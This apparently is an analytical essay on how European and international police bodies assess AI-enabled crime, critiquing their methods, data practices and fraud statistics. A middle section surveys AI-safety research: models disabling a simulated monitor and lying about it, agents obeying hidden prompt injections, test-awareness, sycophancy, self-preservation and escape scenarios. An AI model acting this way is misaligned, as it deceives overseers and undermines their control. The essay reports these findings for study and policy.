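The ranking steers police work. In its plans for 2026 to 2028, Europol (2025) states that the priorities governments set from the latest SOCTA will largely determine which operations it supports. Those operations supply the main evidence for its next assessments. If governments made AI-enabled fraud a priority, Europol would support more such cases and find more of them in its files, whether or not the crime had grown. This effect can't have distorted the 2026 IOCTA much, because few of the cases it describes involve AI, but it could make later claims of growth hard to interpret.

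Academic criticism goes beyond the methods of these assessments. *The many faces of organized crime in Europe*, a book chapter on their history, describes organised crime as a social construct that reflects policy choices and beliefs more than most other crimes do. Victims can recognise a burglary, but someone has to decide which offences, committed by which people, count as organised. Someone also has to decide what counts as "AI-enabled crime", which could mean any offence in which someone used a chatbot.

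### Companies with something to sell

Security companies stand to gain from alarm about AI, and they help write the literature. Trend Micro co-wrote the 2020 joint report. In the 2026 IOCTA, Europol cites Trend Micro, Check Point, Intel 471 and Picus Security for details of ransomware and hacking groups. Police need these companies because the companies monitor customers' networks, see attacks that victims never report, and help find and dismantle criminals' servers.

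Trend Micro searched for malware that used AI and stated in the 2020 report that it had found none, though a discovery would have been better for business. This is the best evidence against a simple conflict of interest. The choice of subjects is probably a greater risk, since a company has less reason to study dangers that its products do not address.

Thorn, an American non-profit that makes software for detecting new abuse images, is a more troubling case. Since 2022 it has campaigned in Brussels for a law that would oblige messaging companies to use such software. Computer Weekly obtained emails between Thorn and Europol from September 2022 to May 2025, many of them heavily redacted. They show that Europol sought help getting access to image classifiers and that Thorn presented its own classifier at Europol's headquarters. Europol says it has never considered a Thorn model for its own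 use. The emails show that Thorn had unusually close access for an organisation with a stake in the law, but not that it changed Europol's position.

### Europol's own AI

Europol was building its own AI systems while it warned about criminals. In 2020 and 2021, police broke into the encrypted phone services EncroChat and Sky ECC and secretly ran a third, Anom. Europol passed the captured messages between national forces and kept copies. EncroChat alone produced more than 60 million message exchanges, too many for analysts to read, so Europol planned seven machine learning models to narrow them down.

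The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which independently checks how EU bodies handle personal data, inspected Europol in September 2021. Inspectors found almost no documents from the models' development and no assessment of the risk of bias, according to Computer Weekly. Europol had argued that the models posed no new kind of risk to people's rights. It paused the work after the EDPS intervened and never used the models, but an internal plan from 2023 listed 25 possible new ones.

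One system already in use is EU Cares. American technology companies report suspected child abuse images to a clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Since October 2023, Europol's software has downloaded these reports, compared them with its own records and sent them to national police. It had made 780,000 referrals by January 2025. German police receive such reports directly, and in 2024 they found that 48.3 per cent of 205,728 had no relevance under criminal law. At the same rate, about 377,000 of Europol's referrals would concern no crime, though this is only a rough indication because laws differ between countries. A mistaken report can make an innocent person a suspect in a child abuse case. The EDPS found that Europol had not fully assessed this risk, and Europol agreed to label doubtful data as unconfirmed.

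Inspectors returned in July 2025 to examine Europol's face recognition, among other things, and EDPS (2026) published a summary of the results. The system returned 50 candidates for every search, although the EDPS had recommended a minimum score or a shorter list. A search for someone who wasn't in the database would therefore return 50 wrong faces. The logs didn't record the matching scores or the order of the candidates, so nobody could later check how highly the system had ranked the face an analyst chose. By default, the logs kept only the latest 250,000 entries instead of three years' worth. Europol was also still producing leads from an older system, using images below its current quality standard.

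The inspectors found no particular problem with the specialists who check the matches, and they judged Europol's searches of the EU's shared police database mature. They made 29 recommendations in all. Keeping a record of each result is a basic requirement of Interpol and UNICRI's toolkit, and Europol did not fully meet it.

The most serious allegations concern data storage. *They protect the law while breaking it*, by the German newsroom CORRECTIV and its partners, describes a network that Europol created to process seized computers and phones. By 2019 it held at least 2,000 terabytes. That year Europol's own data protection officer warned that 99 per cent of the agency's operational data was stored there without basic safeguards, including data on people not suspected of anything. Former officials also described a second system, known as the "Pressure Cooker", which they said Europol had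 concealed from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) for years. Europol denies hiding any system and says the name was a nickname for a lawful one. Europol's internal documents support the account of the first system well. The claim of concealment rests more on anonymous sources and a few emails, in one of which a staff member warned that the EDPS might soon learn of the "irregular situation".

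### Harm by companies and governments

Some criminologists would object to the police framing even if Europol's data were flawless. In 1949 Edwin Sutherland examined the records of the 70 largest American companies and found 980 legal decisions against them, for offences such as price-fixing and false advertising. Only about one in six came from a criminal court. He concluded that the usual picture of crime reflected whom the authorities prosecuted. Paddy Hillyard and Steve Tombs later proposed studying social harm whether or not the law calls it crime, because unsafe workplaces and pollution injure many people without giving the police an offender to arrest.

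Applied to AI, this criticism identifies a real gap. The assessments and foresight reports that Europol, Interpol and UNICRI have published since 2020 present AI developers as partners, sources of information or companies whose products criminals exploit, but never as possible offenders. Europol comes closest in the IOCTA's discussion of fraudulent advertising, where it complains that large technology platforms, unlike banks, do not risk losing a licence for facilitating financial crime. It acknowledges in a note that EU law allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a platform's worldwide turnover. It makes no similar comparison for companies that build AI models.

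The police focus on offenders can leave out harm caused by carelessness. Europol describes offenders who train models on real abuse material, but in December 2023 Stanford researchers found links to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection used to train popular image generators. Those links could have ended up there without anyone intending harm. A criminologist of corporate harm would ask who had failed to check the collection and whether the law should punish such carelessness, questions that police analysts looking for offenders have little reason to ask.

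Practice may be changing faster than the written assessments. In February 2026 French prosecutors searched the Paris offices of the social network X, with Europol's support. Their investigation covered sexual deepfakes made with Grok, X's built-in chatbot.

Europol's IOCTA is also selective about governments. It discusses states that use criminal hackers as proxies, with a pro-Russian network that attacked public websites as its main example, but not harm that EU governments might cause with AI. Fair Trials, a group that defends the rights of suspects, spent years campaigning for a ban on software that predicts who will commit crimes, and the EU's AI Act now contains a partial ban. Computer Weekly reports that Europol was meanwhile urging the Commission to avoid limits on police AI in the same law.

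### Replies to the critics

Europol's legal mandate explains much of what it omits, since other authorities supervise companies and courts review governments. Many who criticize these omissions would also be alarmed if a police agency began judging technology firms on its own authority. But the mandate does not explain which extensions of it Europol seeks. Europol has pressed for more data and more freedom to use AI, and has shown far less interest in powers over the companies that make the technology.

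These crimes also have real victims. By June 2023, police had made more than 6,500 arrests with the help of the EncroChat messages, many for drug trafficking and violence. This is strong evidence that access to encrypted messages can help police solve serious crimes, but weaker evidence for access to everyone's messages, because police obtained these by hacking one service that criminals favoured. The argument for automation is simpler for abuse images, because reports from American companies had become too numerous for Europol to process by hand.

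Self-interest also doesn't explain why people without police powers reached similar conclusions. The participants in University College London's 2019 workshop, about half of them academics, also put impersonation at the top of their list. Researchers who study future crime benefit when funders worry about it, but they don't gain access to anyone's messages.

The most important replies concern safeguards and outside supervision. According to the European Commission, the 2022 revision of Europol's law largely aligned its data protection rules with those for other EU justice agencies and national police. It also created a fundamental rights officer inside Europol. Statewatch objected that the management board appoints this officer on the executive director's proposal, and that the officer reports to the director. The officer has admitted in assessments that no tools yet exist for judging AI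 systems against fundamental rights. Internal warnings can still have an effect, since Europol's data protection officer exposed the storage problem in 2019.

The 2026 proposal would rely more on such internal checks. EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026), by a coalition of campaign groups, points out that Europol could begin sensitive processing without the EDPS's prior approval if it considered the matter urgent, or if the EDPS had not replied within two months. The Commission presents the reform as improving accountability, according to the European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation*. The EDPS supports a stronger Europol but wants stricter limits on why and for how long it keeps data, according to Eunews' *Europol* (2026).

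Outside supervision has partly worked. The EDPS stopped the EncroChat models and obtained changes to EU Cares. Computer Weekly's *MEPs urge European Commission to take action over Europol’s shadow IT* reports that 19 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to demand action after the revelations about Europol's storage. National governments also refused to let Europol carry out some investigative measures itself, according to Statewatch (2025). But the EDPS closed its monitoring of the old network in February 2026 with 15 of 150 recommendations still outstanding, some of them on basic security. When the parliamentarians who oversee Europol asked for a detailed report on its AI, they received four pages of general description.

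A Court of Justice ruling in November 2026 made the limits of the supervisor's power clearer. In 2022 the EDPS had ordered Europol to sort or delete large amounts of data it had kept without establishing whom they concerned. Within months, EU lawmakers changed the rules so that Europol could keep using much of the data under certain conditions. The EDPS sued, and the court dismissed the case because the change did not directly affect the supervisor's legal position. Alexandersson (2026) notes in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* that the judges did not decide whether the change was lawful. Someone whose data Europol had kept might be able to raise that question, but few such people know they are in its files.

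## The alignment researchers' view

Civil liberties groups object to police bodies' proposals on AI crime. Researchers who work on keeping advanced AI under human control object less, and many of them study fraud, hacking and abuse images themselves. But they think crime is only part of what could go wrong, and that deterring offenders would do little about the rest. The fullest statement of this view is in three international documents from 2026.

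### Risks with and without an offender

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. General-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and AI agents, can do many kinds of task. More than 100 experts worked on this edition under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The series began after a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England.

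Malicious use is another name for misuse, and Bengio and colleagues include in it criminal use of generated content, manipulation of people's beliefs, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions happen when a system fails or behaves in harmful ways that nobody wanted, and they range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, and can arise even if every system works and every user means well. The team examines two of these, lost jobs and weaker human judgement. In one clinical study, doctors who had used AI for several months to find tumours became about 6 per cent worse at finding them without it.

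Only four of these eight risks involve an offender. Most of what Europol and Interpol write about AI falls under criminal content and cyberattacks. An analyst who follows routine activity theory and starts by looking for a motivated offender will not find one in the other four. The threat of prison does not deter a faulty model, and arresting the user would not correct the training that produced the fault.

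Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A person might order an AI system to escape control, out of malice or because they believe AI systems deserve freedom. A weakness in a system can also help an offender. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists, describes tests in which attackers hid instructions in material that coding agents read. The agents ran the attackers' malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

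The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025, and it covers more ground than Bengio's team, including human rights, jobs and the environment. It treats AI-generated abuse images and deepfakes as serious present harms. It also warns that AI agents can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop", and that institutions designed to oversee simpler software are a poor fit for them. Some harm without an offender has probably already happened. The panel links several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to chatbots that reinforced whatever their users believed, and families have taken companies to court over suicides. The panel's work is at an early stage, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027.

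*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a research agenda that grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. The agenda covers assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems in use. This year the group gave societal resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb failures and misuse, its own heading because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Several of the priorities are also relevant to policing, such as removing abuse images from training data and helping defenders repair software faster than attackers can exploit it.

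The agreement among the three documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio chaired the first, co-chaired the UN panel and sat on the steering committee in Singapore, and the Singapore group drew on his report. The documents still show that a large and varied group of scientists is willing to list loss of control alongside fraud.

### How control could be lost

Nick Bostrom described the control problem to UN delegates in 2015, referring to future machines. Bengio and colleagues have since broken the problem into three conditions that would all have to hold for humans to lose control of an AI system. The system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position in the world that let it do so.

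An AI system's relevant abilities include carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, evading monitors and copying itself to new computers. Researchers have seen crude versions of several of these in laboratories. When experimenters told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The instruction pushed the models towards extreme behaviour, so the experiment is better evidence of what they can do than of how often they would do it.

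A harmful tendency could come from misalignment, which training can produce by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. During training, going to the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward, so the researchers could not tell which the agent had learned. In another experiment, feedback made models better at convincing human judges that their answers were right, but the answers did not improve, so a supervisor who relied on those judges would have thought the training was working.

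The risk an AI system poses depends as much on what it has access to as on its goals. An agent that manages a company's cloud computing can rent a server, but a chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries cannot, however misaligned it is.

Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. Agents have been getting better at long tasks. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel expects that if this rate continues, agents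 will soon manage work that takes human programmers days or weeks.

In July 2026 Casper and Mindermann still held that current AI abilities fell short of what a loss of control would require, but they described ways it could happen without an AI rebelling. People might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and some agents already earn cryptocurrency to cover their own running costs. Scientists in the group fear that such agents could spread online like an invasive species. People might also gradually lose control as companies and governments hand over more decisions to AI.

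### Tests and limits

Independent assessors check medicines and aircraft before the public uses them, but the United Nations panel found that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. Casper and Mindermann want independent testers to have deeper access. They describe arrangements that would protect the company's secrets by keeping testers from directly accessing the model's inner workings, and would also keep the company from seeing exactly which tests they ran.

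Better access would not solve every problem with testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, examined Claude 4.6, made by the American company Anthropic. The model's responses mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo concluded the results could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. Testers can also miss faults they do not look for. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests did not reveal that an updated version of its GPT-4o model flattered users so much that it endorsed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

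Because tests of a model's character are unreliable, some researchers concentrate on the conditions in which it operates. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, recommends limiting a system's deployment context (the job it does and the setting in which it does it), its affordances (its means of affecting the world, such as an internet connection or a payment account) and its permissions (what it may do with those means). This approach is close to situational crime prevention, since it can work before anyone has established what the system is inclined to do.

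A police force could apply such limits to the missing-persons agent that might mark doubtful sightings as confirmed. The agent's context is high-stakes because a wrongly closed case could lead to a death. It needs to read reports of sightings but does not need the open internet. The force could let it suggest closing a case but allow only an officer to make the decision and write the official case notes. The agent might still be misaligned and make poor suggestions, but it could no longer end a search by itself.

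Such limits make an agent less useful, since it saves less time if it must wait for an officer. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to loosen them. They argue that society will then probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger. They consider it highly unlikely that society would never face a loss of control threat. The argument is theoretical, gives no estimate of probability, and assumes that current trends continue. It explains the paper's emphasis on preparing for failure.

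### Warning signs and recovery

Preparation requires agreement on what counts as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues found that published definitions differ on whether it has to be permanent and how intelligent the system has to be. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales: severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop. From these they drew three degrees:

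- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. An agent that pays a company's suppliers twice for one morning would be an example.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. An agent that spread through hospital networks in several countries for weeks would qualify.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

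The distinction matters for police because a bounded case could at first look like an ordinary cyberattack. It also guards against false alarms. If officials call every deviation a loss of control, people may stop listening before a serious one occurs.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. The paper is from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Kelly is a retired FBI agent. The paper separates an indicator, behaviour that would be a warning sign if it happened, from an indication, evidence that it has happened. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and a gradual drift in behaviour after release.

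Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine the evidence into warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 means consistent patterns across many deployments, and level 4 means widespread incidents that cause measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The researchers report that all seven indicators have appeared in both experiments and deployed systems, which implies at least level 2 by their definitions.

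Crime analysts know this kind of document and its weakness well. Van Duyne and Vander Beken criticised Europol's early assessments for lacking a unit to count, and the warning levels have the same problem. If one company reports every time a model gets round a restriction and another reports only the cases that cause damage, nobody can tell whether incidents are isolated or widespread. Casper and Mindermann therefore list shared incident reporting among the needs that affect every area of AI safety.

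Recovery is the least developed part. Stix and colleagues call for emergency plans that are broad in scope and easy to activate, and the Singapore group's guidance on agents includes interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent while it is running. Both would be hard if an agent had copied itself onto rented computers in three countries. Someone would have to find the copies, cancel the agent's passwords and payment accounts, and persuade hosting companies under three legal systems to cut it off at about the same time. Police already struggle to coordinate this kind of shutdown for fake bank websites, even though those sites do not copy themselves.

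### The crime bodies' documents by category

The police bodies' main publications on AI cover these categories unevenly. The table sets them out in order of date.

| Document | Misuse | Malfunction | Loss of control | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europol, UNICRI and Trend Micro, 2020 | The main subject | A neural network that hid data in maps, presented as a trick criminals might copy | The phrase appears, but refers to people's shrinking command over daily life | Automatic trading that amplifies price falls, presented as an opening for criminals |
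| Interpol, *Beyond Illusions*, 2024 | Fraud, forged evidence and false identities | Errors by software that detects fakes | Outside its subject, synthetic media | Suspects dismissing genuine recordings as fake |
| Interpol and UNICRI toolkit, 2024 | Unlawful or excessive use by police | The main subject, including wrong matches and bias | A question about stop commands, and "existential threats" as an example of catastrophic impact | Loss of public trust, and environmental cost |
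| Europol, SOCTA, 2025 | AI as a "catalyst" for crime | Outside its seven key threats, which are all crimes | Outside its seven key threats | Organised crime destabilising society, with AI speeding it up |
| Europol, IOCTA, 2026 | Voice bots, criminal language models and abuse images | Outside the criminal investigations it draws on | Outside the criminal investigations it draws on | The "velocity gap" between offenders and police |
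| UNICRI's *Progress Without Compass* (2026) | Articles on AI and cybercrime | In none of the article titles | An editorial on control over how people use technology | Laws and institutions falling behind technology |

Misuse appears in every row. Malfunction is a central concern only in the toolkit, because only the toolkit is about systems that police themselves run. Interpol and UNICRI wrote about unintended harm there, where a police force would be responsible for it. The documents about criminals treat a fault in an AI system as a means of committing crime.

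The entries under loss of control are the thinnest, and the phrase is not a reliable sign of the topic, since the 2020 report uses it in another sense. *Progress Without Compass* is an issue of UNICRI's magazine from May 2026. Four of its 23 article titles mention AI, and all four concern cybercrime or cybersecurity. In the opening editorial, Leif Villadsen, the institute's acting director, uses neither "alignment" nor "loss of control", although control is one of his main themes. He compares the present to the myth of Daedalus, who built wings for his son Icarus but "cannot control how they are used". He also cites the atomic bomb as a case in which science advanced faster than the means of governing it. The United Nations panel makes a similar complaint about AI. But in both of Villadsen's examples a person decides how to use the invention, while alignment researchers also worry that AI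 systems might choose their own course of action.

### When everyone assumes someone else is responsible

Police bodies have a good answer to the charge that they neglect this danger, because Interpol's constitution and Europol's mandate limit both agencies to crime. Neither agency was set up or staffed to judge whether a company has trained a model safely. There is also a strong case for putting people already suffering harm first, since an analyst who spends a month on hypothetical AI systems cannot spend that month looking for children abused on the next platform like Kidflix.

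Other institutions handle the safety of models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests them before and after release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess and mitigate the risk of losing control. Stix and colleagues note that a 2025 California law includes loss of control among the critical incidents that developers must identify, respond to and report. Specialisation is also normal. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm from their 2026 edition, partly because the UN panel and others would cover broader concerns. Europol can reasonably leave some subjects to others too.

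This is a convincing defence of what Europol puts in its threat assessments, but less convincing evidence that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, the UN panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and the Singapore group excludes policy research from its scope. These restrictions help scientists from rival countries to agree, but they mean that none of the three groups assigns the work to anyone.

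The institutions that could do the work are still weak. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found them fragmented, concentrated in companies and rarely tested to see whether they work. It concluded that without independent assessment, assurance that models are safe rests largely on "developer goodwill". According to Casper and Mindermann, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and no single actor can make AI agents safe.

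This kind of gap is easiest to see in an emergency. Suppose an agent escapes a company's test environment and breaks into computers abroad, as has happened on a small scale in tests that AI companies disclosed in 2026. One computer's owner reports the break-in to the local police, who open a hacking case and look for a human hacker. The company knows its agent has misbehaved but tells only the regulator in its own country. A government safety institute has tested the model and might recognise its methods, but never sees the police file. None of them has enough information to stop the agent, even though they have all followed the rules.

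To close this gap, investigators could routinely ask whether software had acted without instructions, and police forces and safety institutes could agree in advance whom to call. Neither step would require Europol to predict when machines might escape control. The police and the institutes could also rehearse their response to a loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe two exercises that simulated one, which confirmed their suspicion that policymakers knew little about what it would involve.

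The need is greatest in countries that have no safety institute. The UN panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Nearly all of them have a police force connected to Interpol, so in much of the world the first official to hear about an escaped agent would probably be a police officer.

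## How much AI adds to crime

If criminals are already doing great damage with AI, Europol and Interpol have good reason to put misuse ahead of dangers that may never arrive. But UNICRI has admitted that nobody knows how much damage criminals are doing with it. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, which UNICRI launched in August 2026, put criminal use of AI first among the questions that researchers had not adequately answered. She found "no systematic, comparable evidence" on how fast or how widely criminals are taking up AI, or on how much it helps them. Police hear about AI through individual incidents, and neither their records nor victims' reports are set up to capture its use. She warned that policy therefore follows a few striking cases.

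Earlier in the same issue, Lucente repeated two claims Interpol made in March 2026, that fraud cost 442 billion dollars worldwide in 2025 and that AI makes fraud far more profitable. In August Interpol added a third, that AI enables 55 per cent of reported cybercrime in Africa. None of the three measures how much crime AI has added, though journalists and officials have quoted them all as measurements.

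### "4.5 times more profitable"

In its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), Interpol estimated that fraud schemes using AI are 4.5 times more profitable than others. Its press release (Interpol, 2026) left out the word "estimated" and listed the claim first among the key findings. The assessment's footnote cites Chainalysis, an American company that traces cryptocurrency payments. These payments are recorded on a public ledger, the blockchain, so Chainalysis can see what scammers receive and some of what they buy.

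Burns Koven (2026), Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence, explained the comparison to a United States Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*. Chainalysis identified scams that had paid sellers of AI tools in cryptocurrency. Many of these sellers were Chinese vendors on the messaging app Telegram who offered face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. Scams with such payments took in an average of 3.2 million dollars, about 4.5 times the 719,000-dollar average for scams without them.

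That ratio compares revenue, not profit, because Chainalysis did not subtract what the scammers spent on wages, software and money laundering. It also covers only scams that collect cryptocurrency, but Interpol applied it to financial fraud in general. The fraud that countries most often report to Interpol is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to make a company pay.

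The ratio cannot show that AI caused the higher revenue, because large gangs may be more likely to buy AI tools. Suppose large gangs take in 5 million dollars each and small ones 500,000, whether or not they use AI. If 60 per cent of the gangs that buy AI tools are large, the buyers will average 3.2 million. If only 5 per cent of the other gangs are large, they will average 725,000. The ratio is then 4.4, even though AI did not raise any gang's revenue.

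Chainalysis's own data suggest that something like this is happening. By the same method, scams that use phishing kits (ready-made fake websites and messages) earn 688 times as much as ordinary scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk earn 238 times as much. A phishing kit is very unlikely to increase a gang's income that much. Burns Koven argued that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once, noting that scams linked to AI sellers received about 35 payments a day, compared with four for the rest. But a gang with a large staff would also receive more payments a day.

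The comparison could also understate the effect of AI. Burns Koven noted that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis cannot see, so the group counted as not using AI includes some scammers who do. If the tools work, those users raise that group's average and narrow the gap. Because the blockchain dates every payment, the company could run a better test with data it already has, comparing each scam's income before and after its first AI purchase with the change in income at similar scams that bought no AI tools.

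The figures changed further as others repeated them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and uses AI to summarise them. One entry, *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), attributes 14 billion dollars in losses to AI-assisted impersonation. In Burns Koven's testimony, 14 billion is the total that Chainalysis had traced to cryptocurrency scams of every kind, with or without AI. The OECD warns that the monitor's entries do not represent its official views, but a researcher who adds up the losses in them would count the whole 14 billion as harm from AI.

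### Fraud losses of 442 billion dollars

Interpol was more careful with its figure for total losses. It said that victims often do not report fraud, and introduced the 442 billion dollars with the words "one estimate suggests". The estimate comes from the *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025). The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit network of companies and public bodies, produced the report with Feedzai, which sells fraud-prevention software. The polling company Opinium surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 countries and territories through online panels, and 23 per cent said they had lost money to a scam in the previous 12 months.

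GASA multiplied the share of people who lost money by the adult population and by the average loss. For the United States, where 558 of 2,500 respondents had lost money, the sum was:

558 ÷ 2,500 × 267 million adults × $1,086.70 ≈ $64.8 billion

The American interviews took place in February and March 2025, so most of the losses date from 2024, although Interpol reported the total as a 2025 figure. The total also covers only the places surveyed.

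Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* reported GASA's estimate as a rise, but GASA had put losses at 1.03 trillion dollars the previous year, according to European Business Magazine's *Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Feedzai Unveil 2024 Global State of Scams Report* (2024). Fraud did not fall by more than half in a year. GASA had stopped extrapolating to countries it did not survey and had begun to discard at least the highest 2 per cent of reported losses, and it cautioned readers against comparing the two years.

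Other estimates for the United States show how much the results depend on the method. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) reports a survey of more than 5,100 adults chosen at random from the population rather than from people who had joined an online panel.

| Source | What it counts | Yearly losses in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints that victims filed in 2024 | $16.6 billion |
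| GASA | Losses that an online panel reported in early 2025 | $64.8 billion |
| Gallup | Losses in 2025 that a random sample reported | $68 billion |
| Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency | Official estimate that allows for unreported scams | Up to $158 billion |

GASA and Gallup estimate nearly the same total loss, but they differ on how many people lost money and how much each lost. In GASA's survey, 22 per cent of American adults lost money, about 1,100 dollars each. In Gallup's survey, 6 per cent were victims, and they lost about 4,500 dollars each. The totals are therefore probably close by luck.

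None of these calculations separates scams that used AI from scams that did not, so even an exact total would not show how much AI had added. Interpol also reports that the fraud alerts police forces circulate through it rose by 54 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but this figure does not show AI's contribution either. Interpol presents the rise in its key findings as a sign that police are cooperating better, and later as evidence of the scale of the crisis, and more alerts could mean either.

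### "55 per cent" of African cybercrime

Interpol (2026) announced on 3 August that AI "is enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". The figure comes from a survey of police, cybersecurity units and judicial authorities for Interpol's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026). Interpol sent the survey to 49 countries and 36 replied, including nearly all the countries in West Africa but little more than half of those in East Africa.

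Interpol does not print the question, but it lists the possible answers as "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" and "not sure". The 55 per cent is the sum of 47 per cent "occasionally" and 8 per cent "frequently". These are almost certainly shares of countries rather than crimes, because a single crime cannot involve AI occasionally. The percentages fit this reading, since 17 of 36 countries is 47 per cent and 3 of 36 is 8 per cent. On this reading, 20 countries told Interpol that they saw AI in cybercrime at least occasionally.

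The true share of crimes involving AI could then be far lower than Interpol's 55 per cent. Suppose every country had the same number of cases, and AI played a part in 5 per cent of them where officials answered "occasionally", 40 per cent where they answered "frequently", and none elsewhere. AI would have played a part in under 6 per cent of all cases, but the survey would still have produced the 55 per cent figure.

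It could also be higher than officials think, because few of them can recognise when AI has been used. In the same survey, only 22 per cent of digital forensics units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. Interpol writes that it checked the answers against security companies' data to remove bias, but those companies mostly count infected computers, malicious software and known network weaknesses, which do not show how often criminals used AI. Interpol also calls the 55 per cent a dramatic increase but gives no figure for any earlier year.

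Journalists disagreed even about the number of countries. *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026), from the investigative reporting network OCCRP, gives 26, probably by mistake, since Interpol gives 36 throughout. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* gives the correct number but treats the 36 as all of Interpol's African members. Both articles repeated the 55 per cent as a share of crimes, as Interpol's own press release had done. The OECD's monitor then recorded the claim as an incident, under the title *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026).

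Interpol's other evidence for a surge in AI crime in Africa has similar problems.

- **Losses.** Interpol reports that cybercrime losses rose from 192 million dollars to 484 million in a year and blames mainly AI-assisted scams, stolen passwords and automated deception. The number of victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. These figures closely match what Interpol announced after two police operations, Serengeti in 2024 and Serengeti 2.0 in 2025, so they probably show that the second operation covered bigger cases. On the same page Interpol puts the damage to Africa in 2025 at 5 billion dollars or more, over ten times as much.
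- **Sexual blackmail.** Interpol suggests that AI-made images explain a surge in "sextortion", and cites 600,000 detections by the security company TrendAI. Most of these were mass emails from Phorpiex, a network of infected computers that was already sending such threats in 2019. The emails claim that the sender has intimate images, and the sender needs no images at all.
- **Ransomware.** Interpol describes PromptLock, a program that uses a language model to write its own malicious code, as an emerging strain. Three pages later it acknowledges that academics made PromptLock as a concept. The 2020 joint report had treated IBM's DeepLocker in the same way.

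### What the crime figures show

Police statistics count crimes, which Interpol's survey did not, but they rarely record the methods used. They are mainly useful here for checking whether the trend in fraud changed when capable AI became widely available. Losses reported to the FBI rose from about 4 billion dollars in 2020 to 10.3 billion in 2022 and 16.6 billion in 2024. They multiplied by about 2.5 in the two years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and by about 1.6 in the two years after. AI may still have contributed, since the earlier rise was partly due to the pandemic, when people moved much of their lives online, and might have faded without AI. But the figures show no sudden jump that needs AI to explain it.

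Elsewhere, losses have fallen. Singapore's police recorded about 721 million dollars in losses in 2025, less than the year before, according to Interpol. Australians reported losing 3.1 billion Australian dollars to scams in 2022 and about 2 billion in 2024. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* gives 2.18 billion for 2025, up nearly 8 per cent but still far below the 2022 figure. Australia opened that centre in 2023 to coordinate banks, telephone companies and police. Criminals in both countries had the same AI as criminals elsewhere, so if AI was raising losses, something else was lowering them by more. This fits routine activity theory, in which better guardians can outweigh better-equipped offenders.

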